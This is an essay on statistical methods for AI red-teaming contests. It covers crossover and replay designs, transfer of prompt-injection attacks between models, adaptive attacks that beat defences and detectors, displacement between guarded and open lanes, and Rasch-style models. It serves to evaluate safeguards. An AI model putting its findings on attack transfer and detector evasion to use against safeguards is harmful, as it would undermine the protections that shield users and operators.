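Ho and Min suggest designs that randomise people again before the second period, so that some stay with the same treatment. In a contest, this creates four groups: open then open, open then guarded, guarded then open, and guarded then guarded. An ordinary crossover has only the two groups that switch.

Organisers now randomly assign people who started in the open lane either to attack it again or to move to the guarded one. Comparing the two groups' second results gives the safeguard's effect on attackers who have already practised on an unguarded system. A company may want to know this effect in particular, since real attackers can often practise on an older or less protected model before they try their target. Organisers can also compare the two groups who attack the guarded lane second. If people do better there after an hour in the open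 lane than after an hour in the guarded one, practice on an unguarded system helps attackers more than practice on the target.

Ho and Min consider such designs more credible than an ordinary crossover but still do not recommend them for estimating the average effect on newcomers. The first session alone is enough to estimate that effect without further assumptions.

### Replaying recorded attacks

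Carryover arises because people learn. The text of a recorded attack stays the same, so the organisers can submit it to both lanes in any order. This is called a replay, and it gives every attack a result in each lane without anyone getting tired, giving up or choosing a favourite lane.

A replay identifies the safeguard's average effect on a fixed set of attacks if the organisers run each attack often enough to average out the randomness in the system's responses. It works best for attacks made up of a single message or document. In a longer conversation, the attacker's third message may respond to something the system said after the second. If the guarded system said something else, the replayed message would make no sense.

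The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena's comparison of Kimi K2 with thinking on and off was part of a larger replay. Dziemian and colleagues selected up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and goal, for a total of 2,679. They ran each attack once on each of the 13 contest models and two others, except where the goal required processing images and the model couldn't.

Attacks transferred much better from robust models to vulnerable ones than in the other direction. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, though 25% to 64% worked on more vulnerable models. Attacks that had broken GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4, whose robustness fell in between, succeeded more than 10% of the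 time on every other model except Opus, where the rate was between 1% and 5%.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack capable of beating strong safety training exploits a more basic weakness that many models share. Differences in goal difficulty may also explain part of the pattern. Participants broke Opus on only 13 of the 37 goals in the main rounds, and these were probably the easier ones. If so, the 44 attacks did well on other models partly because their goals were easy, while many of the Qwen attacks aimed at goals that nobody achieved on Opus. Comparing transfer rates for attacks on the same goal would help separate the two explanations. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on others, which may have made attacks look more transferable.

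Successful attacks often failed when rerun against the same model, though at least half of those against the Claude and GPT models worked again. An analyst who uses the original successes as the open lane's result and replays the attacks only in the guarded lane would therefore overstate the safeguard's effect. If the safeguard does nothing and successful attacks work again 60% of the time, the analyst would record a 100% success rate in the open lane and 60% in the guarded lane, and would credit the safeguard with stopping 40% of attacks. Rerunning every attack in both lanes removes this error.

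### What the asymmetry implies for carryover

The Arena's replay compared different models, so it is only indirect evidence about a safeguard. But if open and guarded lanes behave like weak and robust models, attacks from the guarded lane should usually work in the open one, while attacks from the open lane should seldom work in the guarded one. This suggests that C(g→o) is larger than C(o→g). If so, a crossover would exaggerate the protective effect.

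Carryover also depends on how many people have a useful attack to reuse, which weakens the inference. In the invented contest with 400 attackers, 80 can break the guarded lane, but 60 of them would break the open lane anyway. Only the other 20 can benefit from reusing a successful attack. If such attacks work in the open lane 80% of the time, 16 more people get through, which is a carryover of 4 points. In the other direction, 120 people can break the open lane but not the guarded one. If their attacks work in the guarded lane only 10% of the time, 12 more people get through, which is a carryover of 3 points. The two carryovers nearly cancel, despite very different transfer rates. If the 10% rate were 20%, the carryover from the open lane would be larger.

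Failed attacks can carry over too, probably more from the guarded lane to the open one than the reverse. Someone who fails in the guarded lane can reuse their blocked attacks, some of which would have worked without the safeguard. An attack that fails in the open lane is much less likely to succeed in the guarded one. If blocked attacks helped 20 more of the 400 people break the open lane, they would add 5 points to C(g→o), and the crossover would overstate the effect by 3 points.

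On the other hand, attackers may learn more in the open lane. They learn very little from a filter that returns the same refusal every time, while in an unguarded system they can see how the model reacts to each change. Carryover therefore seems somewhat more likely to make a safeguard look too strong than too weak, but organisers shouldn't correct their results on that basis. They could search their logs for attacks that the same person had used in the other lane and count how many breaks came from copies. This would measure how much people reuse attacks, but not ideas.

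### Gandalf's resubmitted prompts

Pfister and colleagues, the researchers behind Lakera's password game, also used replay, because each player in their randomised trial had sent a given prompt to only one level. They wanted to know whether the three intermediate safeguards (the word filter, the checker and the long instruction) stopped the same attacks or different ones. They took the last prompt from every session at those levels, whether or not the player had succeeded, and removed duplicates. They then sent each prompt to all three levels, using the same model and application as in the original session. They left out the summarisation application, where it is hard to tell automatically whether the system has refused.

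Only 14.5% of the prompts were blocked by all three safeguards. Some of the others got past one safeguard but not another, so combining the safeguards stopped more attacks than any of them did alone. These results show how different safeguards respond to the same text, which the trial itself could not do.

However, the 14.5% depends heavily on the choice of prompts. The last prompt of a successful session had usually just beaten one of the three safeguards, so all three could block it only if the system responded differently the second time. Pfister and colleagues also discarded as too simple any prompts that the weak instruction at level B had blocked. The stronger safeguards would probably have blocked many of these too, which would have raised the figure. A prompt that avoided a refusal did not necessarily reveal the password. The result is good evidence that the safeguards have different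 weaknesses, but it is not an estimate of how often attackers would beat them.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A replay keeps the attacks the same when the safeguard is switched on, but real attackers change theirs after a few refusals. Replaying only attacks from the open lane therefore overstates how much the safeguard protects, because the attackers who wrote them never had to get past it.

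Suppose there are two kinds of attack. Plain attacks work half the time in the open lane and never in the guarded one. Evasive attacks work half the time in both. People in the open lane have no reason to be evasive, so 90% of their attacks are plain. People in the guarded lane learn from their failures, and 60% of their attacks are evasive.

| Attacks | Success in the open lane | Success in the guarded lane | Apparent reduction |
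|---|---|---|---|
| Successful open-lane attacks, replayed in both lanes | 50% | 5% | 90% |
| Successful guarded-lane attacks, replayed in both lanes | 50% | 50% | None |
| Attacks that people wrote for each lane | 50% | 30% | 40% |

Both replays give misleading estimates of how the safeguard performs against people. The open-lane attacks make it look almost perfect, and the guarded-lane attacks make it look useless, because every attack that succeeded in the guarded lane was evasive. The 40% reduction in the last row includes the attackers' response to the safeguard. Getting such a figure in a real contest would require randomly assigning each attacker's first lane and comparing the results.

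In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, reported that adaptive attacks had overcome 12 defences. The original papers on most of these defences had reported almost no successful attacks.

Replay is still useful alongside a live contest because it can show how much attackers gain by adapting. In the example, the safeguard lowers the success rate of typical open-lane attacks by 45 points, from 50% to 5%. Attackers recover 25 of those points by changing what they write, which raises their success rate in the guarded lane from 5% to 30%. The remaining 20 points are the protective effect against people who adapt. This calculation requires replaying a random sample of all attempts, including failures, because a sample of successes would overrepresent the attacks that work best in the lane they came from.

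The split also helps to predict how long the protection will last. A safeguard that stops 45 points' worth of old attacks but loses 25 points to adaptation within a three-week contest may lose more when attackers have months. If attackers recover almost nothing, either the safeguard is hard to get round or the contestants haven't yet found the way, and the organisers can't tell which by replaying the contestants' attacks.

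## How the lanes and the attackers affect one another

A live attacker's result may depend on what other people are doing, because contestants compete for the same prizes, talk in the same chat groups and choose between the same lanes. A system treats a recorded attack the same way regardless of what others do. Interference occurs when an attacker's result is affected by which lanes other attackers are in, or by the existence of a particular lane.

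Comparisons between lanes usually assume no interference, meaning that one attacker's lane does not affect another attacker's outcome. This is part of the statistician Donald Rubin's stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), which also requires that each treatment come in only one version. Under SUTVA, each attacker has just two potential outcomes, one for each lane. If attackers can affect one another, there are far too many to estimate. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes*, a paper on vaccines, lets a person's outcome depend on who else in the group is vaccinated, so each person in a group of N can have up to 2^N potential outcomes, one for each possible allocation. With 400 attackers in two lanes, each attacker could have more than 10^120 potential outcomes.

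### When effort moves to the easier lane

In an invented contest, attackers have 1,000 hours to divide between two lanes. An hour produces 0.1 breaks on average in a lane without the safeguard and 0.05 in a lane with it. If neither lane has the safeguard, the attackers split their time equally. If only lane B has it, they spend 800 hours in lane A and 200 in lane B.

| | Breaks in lane A | Breaks in lane B | Total |
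|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard in neither lane | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Safeguard in lane B only | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Safeguard in both lanes, effort unchanged | 25 | 25 | 50 |

With the safeguard in lane B only, that lane has 87.5% fewer breaks than the open one. But the safeguard lowers the hourly rate of breaks by only 50%. The rest of the difference arises because most of the attackers' effort has moved to the open lane, which criminologists call displacement. This is also why total breaks fall by only 10%.

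A company that plans to protect its whole product should use the 50% figure if its attackers will keep trying as hard as before. A regulator estimating the reduction in harm when only half of the systems have the safeguard should use the 10% figure. A business that installs the safeguard while its competitors don't would see its own breaks fall by 80%, from 50 to 10. The 87.5% figure exaggerates even this private benefit, because it compares lane B with a lane whose breaks have risen.

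Displacement affects the hourly rate less than the other figures, but the rate can still be wrong. If 800 hours of attacks exhaust the easy breaks in the open lane, that lane's rate might drop from 0.1 to 0.08. The safeguard would then appear to cut the rate by 37.5% instead of 50%.

Attackers in real contests don't always prefer the easier target. In Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest, the three models with the lowest success rates received about 327,000 attempts, and the three with the highest received 199,000 (Gray Swan, 2025). Repeat breaks did not count toward the leaderboards, so contestants who had finished with the easy models had to move on to the hard ones. The top five all ended with 924 breaks, probably the maximum. The three hardest models had 57% fewer breaks than the three easiest, but 74% fewer per attempt, so the number of breaks understated the difference in how hard the models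 were to break. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, by contrast, Dziemian and colleagues recorded more attempts on the weakest model than on the strongest.

Success per attempt also depends on where people experiment. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) describe how teams in Microsoft's contest often worked repeatedly on one level and then took the successful attack to others. That first level gets all the failures, so it looks harder than it is. Similarly, the safeguard will look too weak if people develop their attacks in the open lane, and too strong if they develop them in the guarded lane.

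The researchers therefore also calculated what share of the teams that attempted a level eventually solved it. When teams had to make GPT-4o-mini leak a figure from another email, the share was 60% against a text classifier, 32% against a language model acting as judge, and 17% against all the defenses together. This measure still depends on which teams try each level. But the defenses ranked similarly when the analysis included only teams that had solved several levels, which suggests that uneven participation did not produce the ranking.

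### Displacement and diffusion in crime research

Criminologists have long studied whether protecting one target merely sends offenders to another. Protection can instead reduce crime against unprotected targets nearby, which is known as a diffusion of benefits.

Whether offenders can see a protection affects who benefits from it. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998), the economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt argue that visible precautions such as deadbolts may shift crime to people without them, while hidden precautions may protect everyone. They studied Lojack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police find a stolen car. Nothing on the outside of a car shows whether it has one. Lojack reached different American cities in different years, so they could compare changes in car theft between places with and without it.

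Car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in the Los Angeles area after Lojack became available, according to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*. These figures are simple comparisons over time, so some of the decline may have had other causes. But a general fall in crime is a less likely explanation, because rates of other crimes did not change appreciably. Ayres and Levitt estimated that Lojack buyers received less than a tenth of its total benefit to society.

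An analyst who compared cars with and without Lojack in the same city would have missed this benefit, because thieves were equally likely to steal either. Comparing a guarded lane with an open one can fail in the same way. If attackers can't tell the lanes apart and the safeguard discourages them from attacking, there will be fewer breaks in both lanes, and the difference between the lanes will be smaller than the safeguard's full effect.

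The criminologist David Weisburd and colleagues looked for displacement in a study of Jersey City, New Jersey, published in 2006. Police concentrated on one area with a street drug market and one with street prostitution, but not on the blocks around them. Observers made more than 6,000 visits of 20 minutes each to the target areas and their surroundings. Crime tended to fall in the neighbouring blocks too, rather than simply moving there. Two target areas are too few to show how often this happens elsewhere.

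Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson proposed a way to measure such movements in 2003, the weighted displacement quotient. It compares a target area A, a nearby area B and a control area C, before (0) and after (1) the protection begins:

quotient = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀).

When crime has fallen in the target area relative to the control, a positive quotient indicates diffusion of benefits and a negative one indicates displacement. At −1, displacement has cancelled the whole gain. For the invented contest, the guarded lane is the target and the open lane is the nearby area. If a separate contest with no safeguard has 100 breaks both before and after, the quotient is

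(80/100 − 50/100) ÷ (10/100 − 50/100) = −0.75.

An increase in the open lane has therefore offset three quarters of the reduction in the guarded one. This calculation needs results from before the safeguard was switched on, or from a comparable contest without it, so a single contest with one open and one guarded lane isn't enough.

Contests probably have more displacement than street crime and less diffusion. Drug sellers depend on places where their customers can find them, whereas a contestant can change lanes with a click. Car thieves who encounter a hidden transmitter may go to prison, but contestants who encounter a hidden safeguard lose only a few minutes. People enter contests because they want to attack something, while some real offenders give up when their usual target becomes harder. The 10% fall in total breaks may therefore understate how much breaks would fall with real attackers.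 However, a working attack is text that anyone can copy, so methods can spread much faster than burglars' skills.

### Prizes for the first or shortest break

Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with paired lanes as part of their study of adaptive attacks. For each of five defenses, they chose a task for an AI agent and offered it with and without the defense, using several models. Contestants saw only false model names and did not know that some lanes might have defenses. The attack success rate was higher with the defense on in 17 of the 30 pairs, lower in ten, and the same in three.

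| Defense | Model | Success rate, open lane | Success rate, guarded lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 11.1% | 0.4% |
| PromptGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.3% | 23.8% |
| PromptGuard | Grok 4 | 1.5% | 8.9% |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.8% | 43.7% |
| Spotlighting | Grok 4 | 10.9% | 2.7% |
| Protect AI Detector | Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 12.8% | 32.5% |

Some defenses may have helped attackers, for instance by confusing the model. But PromptGuard and the Protect AI Detector are classifiers meant to detect attacks, so it is hard to see how they could more than double an attack's chance of success.

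The prize rules are a more plausible explanation. The shortest successful prompt for each challenge won $200, and a successful attack scored 5,000 points minus the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that it used. People who had broken a lane had good reason to keep submitting shorter versions of the same attack. Suppose someone succeeds on the tenth attempt, then submits 30 shorter versions, of which 15 work. Their success rate rises from 10% to 40%, although the system is no weaker. A lane will therefore look weaker if people submit more of these shortened attacks to it.

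Analysts can remove most of this distortion by ignoring each person's attempts after their first break. The rest might come from differences between the people who entered each lane, from attacks they brought with them, or from chance. Other contests have used the same kind of prize. According to Yanni in *NEW*, a contestant in HackAPrompt 2.0 with a shorter prompt could take the title and its $500.

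Prizes for being first draw attackers to the lane they think they can break soonest. In the spring 2025 contest, Gray Swan also broke ties by speed, which rewarded contestants for finishing the easy targets quickly. Once someone wins the bounty for the open lane, strong attackers have less reason to stay there and may move to the guarded one. The safeguard will then look too strong early in the contest and too weak later.

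Other rules are meant to push people towards harder targets. In LLMail-Inject, Microsoft started each level at 40,000 points and cut every solver's score for that level by 15% each time a team solved it. A level's only solver kept 34,000 points, while the first of ten teams to solve one kept about 7,900. Each solve therefore lowered the level's value to every other team. In a paired contest, this rule would send more of the best teams to the guarded lane and make the safeguard look weaker than it is.

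Penalties for failed attempts create another problem. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which a team's points for extracting a secret fell by 50 with every scored conversation, reaching zero after 21. Teams could practise without limit or penalty on the same defenses with different secrets. A success rate based only on scored conversations would leave out this practice, and would make the safeguard look weaker than it is if attackers need more practice against the guarded lane.

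### Shared attacks and changing systems

Sharing can bias the comparison in either direction, depending on which attacks people share. Suppose that 40% of attackers would break the open lane and 20% the guarded one on their own, and that half of the people in each lane then see a posted attack. If the posted attack always works in both lanes, the success rates rise to 70% and 60%, so the safeguard's apparent effect shrinks from 20 points to 10. If the attack works only in the open lane, the rates are 70% and 20%, and the apparent effect grows to 50 points. Sharing also complicates estimates of how many attacks nobody has found, because those estimates rely on people searching separately.

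The evidence on how much contestants share is limited. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that had worked across several goals. Four of the groups each had a single author, and nine people contributed to the fifth. This suggests that contestants copied few of these successful attacks word for word, but it is weak evidence about whether they shared ideas, which people can pass on without leaving matching text. The nine contributors to the fifth group may also have known the same technique before the contest.

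SUTVA also assumes that a treatment has only one version, and changing the system during a contest violates this. If organisers strengthen a guarded lane halfway through, the overall result overstates how well the original safeguard protects and understates how well the improved one does. A guarded lane added late can also look weaker than it is, because people arrive with weeks of practice and a collection of attacks.

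LLMail-Inject shows how hard it is to separate the effects of such changes. Before the second phase, the organisers updated a classifier, revised the judge's instructions, added defensive instructions to the system and introduced several other measures, including a blocklist based on attacks from the first phase. One team's earlier attacks could therefore lower another team's chances. No submission in the second phase beat the combined defenses on GPT-4o-mini, and Abdelnabi and colleagues say they can't determine how much each change contributed. The attackers changed too. The original classifier detected 60% of the first-phase attacks that had triggered the forbidden tool, but only 43% of the second-phase ones.

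### Separating direct and indirect effects

In 2008 the statisticians Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran defined four effects that remain meaningful when people influence one another. Their approach assumes partial interference, which *Designs for Vaccine Studies* describes as interference within groups but not between them. A group might be a village or, in a contest, an online community whose members share attacks.

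Researchers estimate these effects by randomising in two stages. They first randomly assign each community to a policy, such as putting everyone in the open lane or half in each lane. They then randomly assign individuals to lanes within the mixed communities. The following results are invented.

| Community's policy | Success in the open lane | Success in the guarded lane | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
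| Everyone in the open lane | 40% | – | 40% |
| Half in each lane | 44% | 26% | 35% |
| Everyone in the guarded lane | – | 20% | 20% |

Each effect is a reduction in success, measured in percentage points:

- The direct effect compares the lanes within mixed communities: 44 − 26 = 18 points.
- The indirect effect compares open-lane attackers in fully open communities with those in mixed ones: 40 − 44 = −4 points. It is negative because attackers in the guarded lane have shared strong attacks that also work in the open one.
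- The total effect compares open-lane attackers in fully open communities with guarded-lane attackers in mixed ones: 40 − 26 = 14 points. It equals the direct effect plus the indirect effect.
- The overall effect compares whole communities. It is 40 − 35 = 5 points for the mixed policy, and 40 − 20 = 20 points for putting everyone in the guarded lane.

An ordinary randomised contest with free discussion would measure only the 18 points. That is close to the 20-point effect of protecting everyone, but only by coincidence. In the earlier displacement example, the direct effect was 70 breaks (80 − 10), the indirect effect −30 (50 − 80) and the total effect 40 (50 − 10).

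*Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* describes a trial in Honduras that used this design. The researchers randomly assigned villages to different shares of treated households, then randomly chose which households to treat. They assumed that villages did not influence each other and that only the share of treated neighbours mattered, not which ones. The second assumption is risky in a contest, where one expert who posts a working attack may affect other attackers more than a hundred beginners do.

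### What organisers can do

The main obstacle to a two-stage contest is finding separate communities. Kahn reports that about 15,000 people belong to the Arena's channel on Discord, a chat service, which effectively puts many contestants in one large group. *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* warns that the two-stage design may not be feasible when people's social circles overlap. Organisers could instead recruit through universities or companies that have little contact with each other.

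Randomising whole communities would make the estimate less precise, because people who share attacks tend to succeed or fail together. With communities of m people, the variance is multiplied by about 1 + (m − 1) × r, where r is the correlation between members' results. With 20 communities of 50 people and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45, so 1,000 attackers provide about as much information as 290 independent ones. Randomising small teams loses less precision, but it deals only with sharing within each team. LLMail-Inject teams, for example, had at most five members, so the factor would be at most 1.2 with the same correlation.

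If the main concern is displacement, organisers can assign each person a fixed number of hours in each lane and offer the same prizes in both. People then can't move their hours to the easier lane, although they can still share attacks or try less hard in one lane. The results would show how the safeguard performs under equal effort, but not how many real attackers would go elsewhere.

Hiding which lane is guarded makes it harder for people to choose the easier lane in advance. It works less well once they start attacking, because they may recognize a filter that returns the same refusal every time. In the SaTML contest, the most successful attackers worked out exactly how the defenses operated. Hiding the safeguard also changes what the contest measures, since a safeguard that relies on secrecy would look stronger when concealed. Microsoft told LLMail-Inject contestants how the defenses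 worked because the organisers wanted to test those defenses against knowledgeable attackers.

Delaying disclosure limits sharing without dividing the community. Gray Swan's 2025 rules required contestants to keep successful attacks private until 30 days after the event. The company can't see private messages, so the rule probably prevents open posting better than private cooperation. Some lanes stay open after a contest ends, so analysts should exclude attempts made after the attacks become public.

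Freezing the system is simpler. Debenedetti and colleagues changed the rules of their contest several times, but kept the models and defenses the same in the practice and scored stages. If a serious fault has to be fixed, organisers can add the repaired system as a new lane and record which version each attempt targeted. If possible, they should keep the old lane running so that both versions face the same attackers over the same period.

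For safeguards that only detect attacks, organisers can avoid displacement between lanes by recording what the model would have done without the detector, as LLMail-Inject did. In its first phase, about 24,400 submissions made the model take exactly the forbidden action, and the detectors caught 21,400 of them, or 88%. Both results come from the same attempt, so it doesn't matter how people divided their time between lanes. But the attackers knew about the detectors and wrote their emails accordingly. The model called the forbidden tool in 19% of detected attempts and only 4% of undetected ones, which suggests that avoiding detection made attacks less effective. The 88% therefore leaves out any protection from forcing attackers to write weaker attacks.

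## Separating attacker skill from safeguard strength

Attackers differ in skill even when they all get the same hours and prizes. Random assignment keeps the comparison between lanes fair, but the overall result doesn't show how much the safeguard helps against a particular kind of attacker. Simple averages can also mislead when attackers have pursued different goals. Models that estimate skill and safeguard strength together can address both problems if their assumptions about how the two combine are right.

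### How unequal attackers are

Participants in attack contests put in very unequal effort, which is easy to mistake for unequal skill. Dziemian and colleagues warn that a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. But the 50 people who did most of the attacking there succeeded about as often per chat as everyone else, so they weren't clearly more skilled.

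The leaderboard of the UK AISI challenge has the same limitation. Gray Swan awarded prizes to 161 people out of thousands. The top ten each had between 835 and 924 breaks, and together they had at least 14% of the contest's total. With 2,000 or more participants, the average was at most 31 breaks. Skill must explain some of that gap, but the leaderboard doesn't show how many attempts each person made. It also can't separate the top five, who tied at 924.

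A contest where everyone can attack the same few targets gives better evidence. The security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran one with 11 challenges over ten days in September 2025. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, report that 504 entrants registered and 217 solved at least one challenge. Among them, 213 solved the easiest challenge and 74 solved the last and hardest.

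The same people tended to succeed across the challenges. We calculate from the published counts that 123 entrants solved all ten of the other challenges, and 72 of them (59%) also solved the last one. Of the remaining 94 active entrants, 47 tried the last challenge and only two solved it. This difference is too large to be luck, though persistence and free time must explain part of it.

In the contest, results also tend to be missing for entrants who solved few challenges. All 47 active entrants who never tried the last challenge had solved fewer than ten. The active group excludes anyone who tried and solved nothing, so its success rates are too high to represent the whole field.

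### The Rasch model

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed an item response model for school tests, in which pupils differ in ability and questions differ in difficulty. *Paper- vs. computer-based assessment in high-stakes testing* uses this model to compare paper and computer versions of a test taken by the same people, a problem much like a paired contest.

The model works with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 20% chance is odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. For a contest with paired lanes, the model is

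log-odds of a break = attacker's skill − goal's difficulty − safeguard's effect.

The last term applies only in the guarded lane. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so subtracting a fixed amount divides the odds by a fixed factor. For example, an effect of 1.79 divides every attacker's odds by 6. "Skill" covers anything stable about a person that helps in both lanes, including patience.

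| Success in the open lane | Odds in the open lane | Odds in the guarded lane | Success in the guarded lane | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.02 | 1.8% | 8 points |
| 50% | 1 | 0.17 | 14.3% | 36 points |
| 90% | 9 | 1.5 | 60.0% | 30 points |
| 99% | 99 | 16.5 | 94.3% | 5 points |

The same safeguard effect therefore produces very different percentage-point reductions for different attackers. A safeguard that divides the odds of success by 6 barely helps against the best attacker in the table.

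Like the other measures, the odds ratio depends on the attempt budget. Suppose a safeguard lowers an attacker's chance of success per attempt from 5% to 1%. The odds ratio is 5.2 for one attempt, 6.3 for at least one success in ten attempts and 18 for at least one in 50.

### Why skill cancels out

Nobody knows an attacker's true skill, but the analyst doesn't need to know it to estimate the safeguard's effect. Let O be an attacker's odds of breaking the open lane, and let R be the factor by which the safeguard divides them. If the two results are independent for a person of given skill, the chances of breaking exactly one lane are

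only the open lane: O ÷ [(1 + O) × (1 + O/R)]

only the guarded lane: (O/R) ÷ [(1 + O) × (1 + O/R)].

An attacker who breaks exactly one lane is R times as likely to have broken the open lane as the other, whatever the value of O. Beginners are much less likely than experts to break either lane, but this ratio is the same for both groups, so the analyst can pool them.

In the invented contest with 400 attackers, 120 people broke only the open lane and 20 broke only the guarded one. Statisticians call these discordant pairs. The estimate of R is 120 ÷ 20 = 6, and its logarithm is 1.79. The standard error of the logarithm is

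√(1/120 + 1/20) = 0.24,

which gives a 95% confidence interval for R from about 3.7 to 9.6. The interval is wide despite the 400 attackers because it depends mainly on the 20 people in the smaller group.

The 60 people who broke both lanes and the 200 who broke neither don't affect the estimate, because their results may only reflect how strong or weak they are as attackers. They do show that skill varies, since only about 36 of the 400 (45% × 20%) should have broken both lanes if everyone had been equally skilled.

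The psychologist Quinn McNemar based a significance test on the same comparison in 1947. Here the test statistic is (120 − 20)² ÷ (120 + 20), or about 71, whereas a useless safeguard would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. The choice of test needs more care in small contests. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions of McNemar's test in 9,595 scenarios. The traditional exact version was too cautious, with a false alarm rate barely above 3% even with 100 pairs, instead of the intended 5%. They recommend a "mid-p" version, whose false alarm rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios. One of their medical examples has seven discordant pairs in one direction and one in the other, for which the exact version gives a p-value of 0.070 and the mid-p version gives 0.039.

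The cancellation also works with many goals. When we multiply the probabilities of all the results in a log, each attacker's skill appears in the numerator only alongside that person's total number of breaks, as the algebra in *An alternative application of Rasch analysis to assess data* shows. Once we know the total, knowing which goals the person broke adds no information about their skill. An analyst can therefore compare people who attacked the same goals and had the same total to see how their breaks were divided between the lanes.

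*Application of the Rasch measurement model in rehabilitation research and practice* explains that this method, conditional maximum likelihood, needs no assumption about how skill varies in the population. That is a major advantage over the frailty models for stopping times, whose conclusions can depend on such an assumption. If an analyst skips the conditioning step and instead fits an ordinary logistic regression with a separate skill parameter for each of the 400 attackers, the estimated odds ratio is 36, the square of the correct value, 6.

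### Two correct odds ratios

The totals give a different odds ratio. In the open lane 180 people succeeded and 220 failed, and in the guarded lane 80 succeeded and 320 failed, so the ratio is

(180 ÷ 220) ÷ (80 ÷ 320) = 3.27.

Neither figure is a mistake. The following mix of attackers would produce the whole table of 400, apart from rounding.

| | Success in the open lane | Success in the guarded lane | Odds ratio |
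|---|---|---|---|
| 200 stronger attackers | 78.5% | 37.9% | 6 |
| 200 weaker attackers | 11.5% | 2.1% | 6 |
| All 400 | 45% | 20% | 3.27 |

The safeguard divides each attacker's odds of success by 6 but the odds for the group as a whole by only 3.27, because the factor for a group is not an average of the factors for its members. Reductions in percentage points do average this way. The reduction is about 41 points for the stronger attackers and 9 for the weaker ones, which average to the overall reduction of 25.

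Statisticians call the 6 a conditional odds ratio, because it holds skill fixed, and the 3.27 a marginal one. *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually randomised trials* lists the odds ratio among the measures whose conditional and marginal values can differ, while differences and ratios of percentages don't have this problem. *Making apples from oranges* stresses that both kinds of odds ratio can be causal and free of confounding and still be unequal, so the gap is not a sign of bias.

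A company that expects attackers like these 400 should use the totals, under which the share who succeed falls from 45% to 20%. A company worried about someone who breaks the open lane 90% of the time should use the conditional ratio of 6, which gives that person a 60% success rate against the safeguard. The ratio from the totals, 3.27, would give 73%. The number of successful attackers falls from 180 to 80, which is a factor of 2.25 rather than 6 or 3.27.

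The two kinds of ratio can give opposite rankings of two safeguards. Phillippo, Remiro-Azócar and colleagues (2025) show in *Effect modification and non-collapsibility together may lead to conflicting treatment decisions* that this can happen in medicine when a treatment works better for some patients than for others. In this invented example, half of the attackers are beginners and half are experts.

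| | Beginners who succeed | Experts who succeed | Average conditional odds ratio | All attackers who succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 5% | 80% | – | 42.5% |
| Safeguard X | 0.3% | 73% | 5.5 | 36.5% |
| Safeguard Y | 2.6% | 40% | 3.5 | 21.3% |

Safeguard X divides beginners' odds of success by 20 and experts' by 1.5, while safeguard Y divides beginners' odds by 2 and experts' by 6. X has the larger average effect on individuals' log odds. But most of that effect is on beginners, who rarely succeed even without a safeguard, so Y stops far more attackers. Phillippo and colleagues recommend comparing both the average effect on individuals and the effect on the population as a whole and, where possible, making separate decisions for each subgroup. A company usually can't choose a safeguard for each attacker, so the number of successful attacks is normally the better guide.

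### Adding goals, practice and discrimination

A safeguard may protect some goals better than others, and the model can estimate a separate effect for each. Suppose a contest has two goals. For the first, 70 people break only the open lane and five break only the guarded one, an odds ratio of 14. For the second, the numbers are 50 and 15, a ratio of 3.3. Pooling the goals gives 120 and 20 again, and the resulting ratio of 6 is not accurate for either goal. The difference between the goals is probably not due to chance, but its size is very uncertain, since the first ratio could be anywhere from 1.4 to 12 times the second.

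With 40 goals, many would have only two or three discordant pairs. A common solution is to assume that effects vary across goals around an average, and to pull the least certain estimates towards that average. If three people broke only the open lane on a goal and nobody broke only the guarded one, the estimated effect for that goal would then be large but finite.

A safeguard's effect may also vary between groups of people. *Testing measurement invariance in a conditional likelihood framework* describes statistical tests that cancel out skill in the same way to check whether test questions work differently for different groups. These tests can consider several characteristics at once. Organisers could adapt them to check whether a safeguard works differently against newcomers and veterans.

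The model accounts for practice by adding a term for the second lane a person attacks. Suppose 200 of the 400 attackers started in each lane, and the discordant pairs divide as follows.

| Order | Broke only the open lane | Broke only the guarded lane | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open lane first | 48 | 12 | 4 |
| Guarded lane first | 72 | 8 | 9 |

Practice helps attackers in the guarded lane in the first row and in the open lane in the second. Multiplying the two odds ratios and taking the square root cancels the practice effect and gives √(4 × 9) = 6. Dividing them and taking the square root gives the practice effect itself, √(9 ÷ 4) = 1.5, so practice multiplies the odds of success by 1.5. As with percentages, this works only if carryover is equal in both directions, but here it must be equal on the log-odds scale.

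Goals also differ in how sharply they separate good attackers from bad ones. The two-parameter model adds this property, called discrimination:

log-odds of a break = discrimination × (skill − difficulty − safeguard's effect).

In the open lane, someone whose skill is one unit above a goal's difficulty succeeds 62% of the time if the discrimination is 0.5, and 88% if it is 2. Someone one unit below succeeds 38% and 12% of the time, respectively, so luck matters more when the discrimination is 0.5.

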